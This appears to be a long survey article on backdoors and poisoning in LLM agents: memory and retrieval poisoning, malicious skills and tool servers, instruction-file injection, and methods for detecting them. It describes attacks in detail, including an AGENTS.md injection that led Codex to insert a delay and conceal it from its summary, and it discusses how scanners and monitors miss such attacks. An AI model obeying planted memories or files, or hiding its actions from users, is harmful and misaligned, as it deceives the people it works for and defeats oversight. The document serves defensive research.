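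Chen and colleagues added a very small number of malicious examples to such a collection. Each one paired a valid request containing a trigger with a harmful action, which for a driving agent was a sudden stop. When a request contains the trigger, the search retrieves the malicious examples and the model copies them. Other requests should retrieve ordinary examples, so the agent drives normally. Triggers from earlier attacks didn't reliably retrieve the malicious examples, so the researchers optimised theirs for retrieval. Because the trigger acts on the search, before the model has read anything, the model doesn't need to have learned any response to it. Truong-Le and colleagues rate the protection from rewording each request before the search, which would break up the trigger, as limited in the original tests.

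*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that AgentPoison assumes an attacker with direct access to the system. This is a strong assumption because someone who can write to a company's database could do plenty of damage without involving an agent. Dong and colleagues dropped it in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). Their attacker is an ordinary user who sends carefully worded queries that lead the agent to write malicious records into its own memory. More than 95 percent of attempts to insert a record succeeded. If several users share one memory store, any of them could attack the others this way.

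The attacker may not need to be a user. *Hidden in Memory* describes attacks in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. Patlan, Sheng and Hebbar at Princeton have also studied false memories. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas illustrates their work with an imagined assistant that goes on a spending spree with its user's credit card because it misremembers something said on Discord, although nobody has hacked it.

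The figure of 95 percent is easy to misread, because it counts records stored and not harm done. For a planted memory to do harm, three things have to happen:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the second and third probabilities were each a half, a 95 percent chance of storage would become a 24 percent chance of harm. All three depend on how the software manages memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that some agents summarise their memories, delete old ones or blend new details into existing entries, any of which can change how likely a poisoned memory is to be retrieved. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for assuming that agents store text exactly as it arrives. An agent that rewrites what it saves may lose the trigger's wording, and the paper presents an attack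 designed to work despite this rewriting.

A deployer could use these differences to choose a safer design, but the agent would probably be less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Those agents presumably also remember more of what their users want them to remember.

A poisoned entry doesn't have to contain an instruction. Srivastava and He (2025) planted records of supposedly successful work so that an agent that learns from experience would imitate them. Such records are harder to filter out than an order to leak a password because they look like accounts of work done well. Another paper titled *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) describes records that are harmless individually and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. A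 filter that checks each record as the agent writes it will let these through.

### Seven attacks on four kinds of agent

Attackers can plant things outside an agent's memory too, but most experiments test a single attack on a single kind of agent. Feng and colleagues ran seven existing attacks in the same framework. BadChain and BadAgent interfere with the agent's planning. PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison poison its memory or documents, and AdvAgent and DemonAgent tamper with its tools or environment.

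The researchers tried these attacks on agents that answer questions from documents, write and run code, use websites and make driving decisions. The payloads included a wrong answer, the deletion of a database, the purchase of the wrong item and a sudden stop. For each attack, they replaced one of the functions $P$, $M$ and $T$ with an altered version and left the other two unchanged. The results therefore measure how well an attack works once the attacker has gained access, but not how hard it is to gain access.

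The first two rows below give the published averages. The other two include the web agent, which the published averages leave out.

| Models and tasks | Planning (%) | Memory (%) | Tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, three tasks | 44 | 78 | 60 |
| Claude, three tasks | 10 | 55 | 23 |
| GPT, with the web agent | 37 | 68 | 52 |
| Claude, with the web agent | 32 | 41 | 17 |

In their abstract, Feng and colleagues describe the GPT figures as "trigger persistence", which suggests that they measure how long a trigger keeps having an effect. But the table with the same numbers labels them as average attack success rates, which don't show how many steps the trigger lasted.

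Leaving out the web agent makes a large difference because most attacks on it failed on three of the four models tested. No attack succeeded more than 9 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini or more than 15 percent with a Qwen model. With Claude, five attacks never succeeded, but BadChain did so 97 percent of the time. That single result raises Claude's average for planning attacks from 10 to 32 percent and removes most of its advantage over GPT. (The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, on which five of the six attacks succeeded at least 86 percent of the time.)

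The planning averages for both companies also come from BadChain alone, because BadAgent requires access to the model's weights. The "GPT" results cover only two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and the "Claude" results cover only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison isn't really between companies. All three models now have much stronger successors.

These averages cover large differences between tasks and between attacks. Against the coding agent, the three memory attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time with Claude and 85 percent with the GPT models, so Claude was only slightly more resistant. In the driving task, they succeeded 43 percent of the time with Claude and 89 percent with the GPT models. The GPT average of 60 percent for tools combines one attack that succeeded 88 percent of the time with another that succeeded 33 percent of the time.

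The finding that memory attacks score highest holds up fairly well. They had the highest published average in four of the five model families, and they still lead the other attacks for both GPT and Claude when the web agent is included. Feng and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, which keeps putting the poisoned text back into the context.

As with backdoors in the weights, task success did not reliably reveal an attack. With AgentPoison active, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 87 percent of triggered coding cases, yet its task success rate was 85 percent, compared with 76 percent without an attack. But the same attack cut GPT-5 mini's question-answering accuracy from 78 to 45 percent, which a deployer would probably notice.

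### Why errors compound in the driving task

On the five open-weight models, BadChain succeeded at least 92 percent of the time in the driving task, compared with 12 to 22 percent when the same models answered questions or wrote code.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors building up. When an agent answers questions, a bad intermediate step doesn't change the documents, so a later step can still find the right one. But a driving agent changes its own situation with every action. If a tampered plan makes the car brake slightly late, the car will be closer to the one in front and moving faster than it should be when the agent makes its next decision, even if the attacker does nothing more. If each step multiplied the car's deviation from a safe course by 1.2, for example, the deviation would be about six times as large after ten steps.

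This explanation is plausible, and it should apply to other agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as one that trades shares. But it doesn't fit the results for closed models well. BadChain succeeded there in 44 percent of driving cases on average and in 43 percent of coding cases. A sudden stop also takes only one bad action, so an attack with that payload can succeed without any build-up. An experiment that varied the number of driving steps would test the explanation better.

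### What delay does to testing

The invoice agent in the earlier example behaved well for forty sessions after reading the altered delivery note. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They looked at four types of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift, and tracked the agent's behaviour over time rather than recording only whether each attack succeeded. One of the two describes the work in an article that Stuff republished from *The Conversation*.

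Some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass checks made one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also look worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack took effect. A reviewer who saw an odd action followed by several normal ones might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

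The article is good evidence that delays like this can happen, but it gives no success rates and all of the attacks were simulations, so it is weak evidence of how often such delays would happen in a deployed agent. Truong-Le and colleagues found the same delay in their review, where 31 of the 34 attacks on memory or retrieved documents take effect only when the agent retrieves the poisoned text.

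Showing an agent a suspicious document and watching what it does next therefore tests only for attacks that take effect immediately. A benchmark that starts each task with an empty memory store can't reveal a poisoned memory, because $R$ has nothing to retrieve.

### Skills and tool servers

Users install skills on purpose, whereas memories build up as an agent works. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. When the agent starts, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system message. If a request seems to match one of the descriptions, the agent reads that skill's full instructions, which may direct it to further files or to a script. The agent can run a script without reading it, and then only the output enters the context.

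An agent uses a skill only when a request matches the skill's description, so an attacker who writes the description also chooses the trigger. User approval offers little protection. A user approves a skill once, often based on a one-sentence description of a harmless task such as converting images, and this approval covers everything the agent can do in all later sessions. It also covers later versions of the skill, so an attacker can publish a harmless version, wait until people have installed it and then make it malicious.

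Tool servers create a similar problem. These programs offer tools to an agent, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it. Truong-Le and colleagues list 33 attacks that tamper with a tool's description or input format and take effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. They also describe "rug pulls", in which a tool behaves well during inspection and changes after deployment. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the deployer has no file to compare with the version they inspected.

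Security researchers have demonstrated several attacks using malicious skills. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 Cato CTRL, a security company's research team, built a skill presented as a GIF maker that also ran ransomware. The ransomware encrypted the user's files while the agent received a normal-looking result.

In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a skill on skills.sh, a large public catalogue, and presented it as a testing utility. Automated activity had inflated its download count and reputation score. Once a developer used it, the skill copied the entire codebase to an outside server. This took four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty. Even a log that the agent can't alter is good evidence only of the events the software records. If the software records only the agent's tool calls, the log may show that the agent ran a script but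 not what the script read or sent.

A demonstration by Air Security in June 2026 came closer to a backdoor. The researchers' skill contained nothing malicious. It directed the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they changed the page after the skill had passed review and people had installed it. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and every security scanner that they tried on the skill had cleared it. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight relied on outside instructions that somebody could change in the same way. (Most of those skills are probably harmless, but their users depend on whoever controls the outside page.)

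Criminals have used these marketplaces too. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign, now known as ClawHavoc, that spread malicious skills through ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw agent skills. Within days, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The attackers gave the skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their ratings. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and an account at least a week old.

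A second campaign ran on skills.sh throughout July 2026. Its malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected software developers' credentials, including keys for cloud services. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained on other sites and on machines where it was already installed. Li and colleagues report that the campaign used inflated rankings, so the number of real victims may be well below 1.7 million.

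These campaigns are much better evidence of criminal activity than anything yet known about backdoors in weights, but they are weaker evidence of dormant behaviour. As Li and colleagues describe them, the skills stole whatever they could once installed or used, without waiting for a particular date or topic. This makes them closer to ordinary malware that reaches its victims through an agent.

### Instruction files

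Coding agents also read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, when they start work on a project. Developers use these files to explain a project's conventions, and agents treat them as trusted.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. The team set up a small program that depended on a malicious library, then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the instructions in that file and added a five-minute delay to the program. The file also contained instructions to leave the delay out of the summary and to add a code comment asking other AI tools not to mention it. A developer who read only the summary could easily have accepted the change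 without noticing the delay.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency (an outside library that a program relies on). That is a fair point about how the attack begins, because the attacker's code was already running on the machine, as NVIDIA accepts, and could have slowed the program down or stolen data without the agent.

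The reply is less convincing about what happens after a developer finds and removes the malicious library. The library's own code stops running, but the delay is now part of the developer's program, in a change that appeared to come from their own agent. The instruction file may also remain, depending on whether the agent's workspace is temporary. Li and colleagues make the same point about skills. A skill that can write to these files can change how the agent behaves in later sessions that don't use it, so uninstalling the skill may not undo the change.

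Settings files carry a similar risk. Li and colleagues report that Check Point Research found a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project run commands as the agent started, before the user saw a prompt asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed that flaw. Agents' trust in instruction files is harder to fix because agents are meant to follow those files.

### Backdoor or lasting prompt injection

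Researchers disagree about whether planted text counts as a backdoor. Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack, and Feng and colleagues use the term for all seven attacks they tested. *Bad Memory* (2026) instead treats poisoned memory as prompt injection that has become more serious because agents now have memory. Srivastava and He also classify planting experiences as an indirect injection attack, although they contrast it with ordinary injections, which don't last.

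Truong-Le and colleagues classify memory poisoning, including AgentPoison, separately from backdoors. Their backdoor class covers triggered implants in skills, workflows and tools as well as in model weights.

Some people call this attack injection and others call it a backdoor, and both are partly right. It works like injection because the model reads some text and acts on it as a clean model would. If the firm in the invoice example gave the same memory store to an unrelated model, that model might well pay the wrong account too. But the agent also behaves normally until someone asks it to pay one particular supplier, and an outside observer would see the same pattern if the behaviour were in the weights.

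It therefore seems reasonable to say that the agent, but not the model, has a backdoor, as long as the planted text takes effect only under a condition the attacker chose. An instruction file that affects every session has no such condition, so "lasting prompt injection" describes it better.

Dash found that the usual defences against prompt injection fail to cover poisoned memory, which suggests that it is more than ordinary injection. The defences probably fail because they look for hostile instructions in content from outside, whereas a poisoned memory comes from the agent's own store. Poisoned memory may also leave different traces from ordinary injection. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up memories through a tool call. A successful attack on them had to include a memory lookup before the email that leaked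 the data, and this sequence was rare in other sessions.

For a deployer, the name matters less than where the planted behaviour is, because this determines how to get rid of it.

| Where the attacker planted it | What removes it | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A clean model | Files and memories that the agent wrote earlier |
| Memory or document store | Deleting the entries or clearing the store | Later entries based on the planted ones |
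| Skill | Uninstalling it | Altered instruction files and copies on other sites |
| Tool server | Disconnecting it | Its earlier results, if the agent saved them |
| Instruction file | Restoring an earlier version | Code that the agent wrote while following it |

Someone who suspects a backdoor in the weights can switch to another model, but this may not fix a poisoned memory, because the new model will read the same store. Switching could still help if the new model is more resistant. *Bad Memory* reports that attack success varies substantially between models and systems, and the figures in *BackdoorAgent* show this too. But even if the harmful behaviour stops after the switch, the poisoned memory may still be in the store.

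Clearing the whole memory store is more reliable, and a deployer can do it without knowing the trigger, which is an advantage over trying to remove a backdoor from the weights. It also erases everything useful the agent has learned about its users. Deleting only the bad entries would avoid this, but someone has to find them first, including any the agent has since written based on the original ones. Researchers have given this kind of repair little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, only 14 repair a compromised system, for instance by cleaning its memory, and 2 deal with recovery after an incident.

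If a developer trains a new model on trajectories recorded while a poisoned entry was active, the behaviour could pass into the weights, as happened with injected text in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with environment poisoning. Clearing the store would then not remove the behaviour.

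## Detecting a backdoored agent

How a defender can check for a backdoor depends on their access to the model and its training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model can inspect the training data. Someone who downloads a finished model has its weights but usually not the data, and a customer who rents an agent over the internet can observe only its behavior. All of them can run standard benchmarks, but the test cases don't contain the trigger, so the results don't reveal the backdoor.

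Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate is useless on its own. Dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which an alarm raises the odds that a case is harmful. If that factor is close to 1, the alarm carries almost no information.

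### Screening the training data

A developer can check every training example with a guardrail model, a separate model that screens text or actions for harm, and delete whatever it flags. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models on the data from their direct and environment poisoning experiments. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

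| Guardrail model | Web tasks, direct | Web tasks, environment | tau-Bench, direct | tau-Bench, environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 69.3 / 0 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 20.8 / 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.4 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.9 |

Every model caught less than 8 percent of the directly poisoned examples. On the web tasks, GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged harmless examples more often than poisoned ones, so deleting what it flagged would have slightly raised the poisoned share of the data. On tau-Bench, it flagged half of the clean examples. Customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers, and the model flagged these whether or not an attack was present.

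The one good result is AprielGuard's 69.3 percent on the environment-poisoned web data, with no false alarms. Those examples contain text that openly orders the agent to do something, which is close to what guardrail models look for. But the filter would still leave a good deal of poison in the dataset of 1,242 poisoned examples:

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381$$

Boisvert and colleagues give 372, which implies a detection rate nearer 70 percent. Either number is well above 225, the smallest number of poisoned web examples that produced any successful attack, but below the 454 that produced a 99 percent success rate. The filtered data could therefore still plant a backdoor, though perhaps not a reliable one. Both thresholds come from direct poisoning and may differ for environment poisoning. A filter would have to catch about 82 percent of the poisoned examples to leave fewer than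 225.

The outlook is worse on tau-Bench. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the most sensitive model there, would miss 158 of the 200 poisoned examples, and 100 directly poisoned examples had been enough for a 97 percent attack success rate.

The guardrail models probably failed because the harm in these examples isn't in any single piece of text. The poisoned step calls a tool the agent is allowed to use and passes it details the agent is allowed to read. The step is wrong only because the customer never asked for it. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence has to take into account the whole interaction and the user's goal.

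A developer can also look for patterns across the whole dataset, which these filters ignore. An attacker has to repeat a payload many times for a model to learn it. In the credential-upload experiment, the poisoned half of the data contained 3,181 copies of one command. A developer could count how often each destination appears in outgoing calls and investigate any that appear in hundreds of unrelated tasks. This might find such a payload with less computation than a guardrail model would need. Neither experiment tested this method, and it would miss a payload that has no fixed destination, such as one that deletes files.

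### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

Someone who has only the finished model can start by comparing its weights with those of the model it came from. This is simplest when the file is supposed to be an unmodified release, because any difference is then suspicious. The Lazarus attack rewrites only a handful of neurons. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would give zero everywhere except at those neurons, which would show where the edit is, while a hash would show only that the file had changed.

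Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because it moves weights throughout the model, with or without poison. Watch the Weights, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, tries to find out what the changes do:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights and $W_{\text{base}}$ the original ones. The method breaks $\Delta W$ down into a few dominant directions, which capture the main changes fine-tuning made to the model's internal processing. To establish a normal range, the defender runs the model on clean data and measures how strongly its activations line up with each direction. The method raises an alarm if a later task takes the agent's activations outside that range.

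Boisvert and colleagues tested it on their backdoored base models. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless tau-Bench tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. An alarm therefore raised the odds of an attack by a factor of 1.03 on tau-Bench and didn't change them on the web tasks.

The researchers blame the clean data used to set the normal range. For tau-Bench, most of it consisted of general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Better-matched data might help, but in the web test the method still flagged everything, even though it was calibrated on 10,000 examples from the same set of websites. A deployer would have to collect clean examples that closely resemble the agent's future work, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent.

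Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved, without asking what the changes did. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two sets of numbers:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x) \right|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of a model's weights that are at most $x$, and $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' values of $F(x)$ at any $x$. The researchers computed $D$ for each weight matrix and kept the highest value. Because harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, the auditor needs a second model for comparison, trained from the same base with the same method but without poisoned data.

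| Model size | Highest $D$, clean training | Highest $D$, poisoned training | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column compares the two models after the same number of training steps. The poisoned dataset was twice as large, so the poisoned model had trained for longer and might have drifted further for that reason alone. The gap is smaller in this comparison, but it doesn't disappear.

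The case for using the audit in practice is weaker. The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. The smaller model comfortably exceeds that threshold, but the larger one falls below it after equal training. Comparing activations separates the larger models better, with a ratio of 1.20, but hardly separates the smaller ones, at 1.04. The researchers trained only one clean model of each size, so nobody knows how much the ratio varies between two clean models, and the audit has no meaningful false-positive rate yet.

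This method also depends on the publisher's honesty. Training the comparison model took half an hour or less on four data-centre GPUs at these model sizes, but the auditor has to know the publisher's training recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a publisher can misstate it. They didn't test how closely the two recipes have to match. A site that hosts models could require publishers to hand over their data and methods, but an ordinary user can't.

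The audit can't replace the direct comparison that exposes Lazarus. If an edit changes 7 of a layer's 10,000 neurons, at most 0.07 percent of the weights in any of that layer's tables differ, so $D$ can't exceed 0.0007, which is less than a quarter of the 0.0030 that clean fine-tuning produced. To find such a small edit, an auditor has to compare the weights one by one with those in a trustworthy copy of the exact version that the attacker edited.

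### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Deployers often have no clean version of a model to compare with the suspect one. Microsoft researchers have built a scanner designed to find the trigger using only the suspect model. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples.

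The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), giving the model only the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation can make it do this. The model reproduces poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner then extracts distinctive stretches of text from the fragments, tests each as a possible trigger and ranks them by their effect on the model.

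It looks for two effects in particular. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. With a real trigger in the prompt, the model attends to the trigger almost independently of everything else. The other is in the randomness of the output, which researchers measure as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to word $i$ as the next word. Asked for a poem about joy, a model could begin in many ways, so $H$ is fairly high. If the trigger makes it write one fixed sentence, nearly all of the probability goes to a single word and $H$ falls almost to zero.

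The search is easier because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The film-review classifier from 2021 also reacted to fragments of its trigger sentence.

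*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies more. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

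These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger or the payload. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The rate matters most to a site that hosts a million models, where even 1 percent would mean 10,000 false alarms.

The scanner's effectiveness on agents is uncertain. The credential backdoor's payload should suit the scanner because the command is always the same. But the trigger is a year, which often appears in harmless text too, and a trigger such as "any request for sneakers" has no fixed wording to recover. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other types of backdoor and should be one defence among several. It examines only the model, so it cannot find a backdoor in an agent's memory or skills.

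The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may not always be strong enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model.

They propose a different method. The defender takes a clean model, which doesn't have to be the one the suspect came from, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

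$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is one of the $N$ prompts, $l$ is a layer, $h_l^{\text{sus}}$ and $h_l^{\text{ref}}$ are the activations of the suspect model and the imitating model, and $\theta$ is the imitating model's weights. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitating model never learns the suspect's response to it. The defender then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they differ most.

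The method is practical because the disagreement extends to prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One test model reacted only to obsessive declarations of love for Harry Potter. A defender is unlikely to type one by chance, but could easily include a few questions about Hogwarts and notice that they scored unusually high.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for eight backdoored models. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. In their tests, an attacker who knew about the method couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

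This result is less conclusive than it sounds. When the researchers assembled the prompts, they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also produces a ranking, so even a clean model has a top ten, and someone has to read the highest groups and decide whether they point to a backdoor. This makes the false alarm rate hard to state. Unfamiliar but harmless material could also score highly, because the imitator hasn't learned how the suspect handles it. Much the same problem made Watch the Weights fail on agents, and the new method was tested on chat prompts instead of long trajectories.

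Other researchers read the model's activations while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers found these features by using triggers they already knew, which a deployer couldn't do.

More promisingly for deployers, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, including some whose training examples didn't contain the trigger. Their AUROC was above 99 percent, so a randomly chosen harmful case had more than a 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The number of false alarms still depends on where the defender sets the threshold.

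### Drawing out the payload by sampling

A defender with the weights can also try to make the model produce the payload without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues did this by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

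Raising the sampling temperature $T$ brings the probabilities of the possible next tokens closer together. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a backdoored model reading an ordinary request is 1,000 times less likely to begin the malicious call than to carry on normally. At a temperature of 2, it is only about 32 times less likely, because the ratio falls to its square root. A clean model has never learned the malicious call, so raising the temperature reveals no similar behavior.

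The researchers gave their models ordinary requests with dates before the trigger year. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, the six backdoored models made the malicious call in at most 0.6 percent of cases. At a temperature of 2, they made it in 2 to 4 percent. The two clean models never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. The researchers suggest flagging a model if it makes the malicious call in more than 0.5 percent of 3,000 trials. This rule caught all six backdoored models and flagged neither of the clean ones.

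This test requires few resources, and the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. If the payload appears in 2 percent of trials, running 150 trials gives the defender about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Recognising the payload is difficult because a real defender wouldn't know what text to search for. Pallakonda and colleagues searched the outputs for text that they knew was in the payload. They suggest using a classifier that recognises dangerous tool calls instead, but they haven't tested this, and their own classifier wrongly flags 16 percent of legitimate calls. At that rate, every clean model would exceed the 0.5 percent threshold many times over. High temperatures also make a model less competent. One backdoored model's tool-call accuracy fell from 90 to 69 percent, so a defender would have many odd calls to sort through.

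Repeating the trials might solve this problem, because random mistakes should differ from one trial to the next, while this payload is always the same upload to the same address. In 1,000 trials, the model that leaked most would produce about 40 near-identical calls. A defender could group the flagged calls by destination and read only the largest groups. The experiment used only one payload, so it is unknown how well this would work for payloads that vary.

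### Why tests for single answers fail on trajectories

A customer who rents an agent can only watch what it does. Researchers have tried using several detectors designed for models that give one answer, but with little success on agents.

The detector DAN compares the internal features of an input with those of clean examples and flags inputs that lie unusually far from them. This works for a classifier of reviews because the input is short and the trigger changes the label, which is all the classifier computes. But DAN missed more than four in five of Yang and colleagues' triggered runs. It also reads the model's activations, so a customer who only rents the agent couldn't run it.

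It probably fails on agents because the backdoor's effect is diluted. If a trajectory contains 2,000 words and the backdoor changes 10 of them, a measure averaged over all the words changes only 0.5% as much as it would if every word were affected. Clean trajectories also differ from one another far more than film reviews do, since one run may take three steps and another thirty. This variation can easily hide a small change.

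In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng and colleagues tested a detector that examines the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, and it also did poorly on trajectories. The idea resembles the entropy measure in Microsoft's scanner. A model that has learned a fixed payload tends to write it with unusual certainty. But an agent writes many things with near certainty, such as tool names, brackets and file names copied from an earlier step, so certainty is a poor sign of an attack. Most of the attacks in *BackdoorAgent* work through planted text and don't change the weights, so the model has no memorised payload. Its token probabilities when it follows a poisoned memory probably look much like those when it follows a genuine one.

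*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes ReAgent, a method designed for agents. It assumes that a backdoor causes a mismatch between what the user asked for, what the agent planned and what it did, and it checks for this at two levels. One check compares each action with the thought before it. The other has the model reconstruct the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts and compares the result with the real instruction.

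When the shopping agent adds "Adidas" to its first search, its thoughts suggest that the user wanted Adidas sneakers. The user asked only for black ones, so the second check, which compares the thoughts with the request, should raise an alarm. The first check, which compares the actions with the thoughts, should catch an upload of credentials that no thought accounts for. Both checks have less to detect when the agent's behaviour is consistent throughout. For example, an agent that always picks the attacker's translation tool still translates the text, which matches both its thoughts and the user's request.

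ReAgent uses the suspect model to do the checking, which is a weakness because the defence assumes that the backdoor won't affect the check. It is still less circular than asking an agent whether it has behaved, because the model has to reconstruct an instruction rather than report its own misbehaviour. False alarms are also likely, because agents change their plans for good reasons. For example, an agent fixing a program may discover that a library is missing and have to install it, although nobody mentioned installing anything.

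### Watching tool calls as they happen

Pallakonda and colleagues use other models to monitor the agent. These models inspect each tool call in two stages before the software executes it.

1. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads only the call and labels it safe, warning or critical.
2. If the label is critical, a larger language model, called the judge, reads the conversation so far and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. Other calls go ahead.

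The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 terminal commands, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were malicious.

| Setup | Malicious calls caught (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 16.35 | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 1.73 | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100 | 0.67 | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 ms |
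| Qwen3.5-2B judges warnings too | 100 | 4.45 | 764 ms |

The recommended version has a false-positive rate of 1.73 percent and uses an open-weight judge, so it doesn't send the user's conversations to another company. Adding the smallest judge made detection slightly worse than with the classifier alone, because that judge approved two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged.

The delay would probably be shorter in real use. The judge read 43 percent of the calls in this test, mostly because nearly a third of all the calls were malicious. If almost all calls were legitimate, it would read about 16 percent of them, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

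The detection rate of 100 percent needs more caution because all 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload. The classifier reads each call without the conversation, so it received practically the same input 3,181 times, and its perfect score amounts to one success on one payload. The judge was tested better because the conversation around the payload was different each time. The researchers give no margin of error for the detection rate and say that coverage of other payloads is a separate question.

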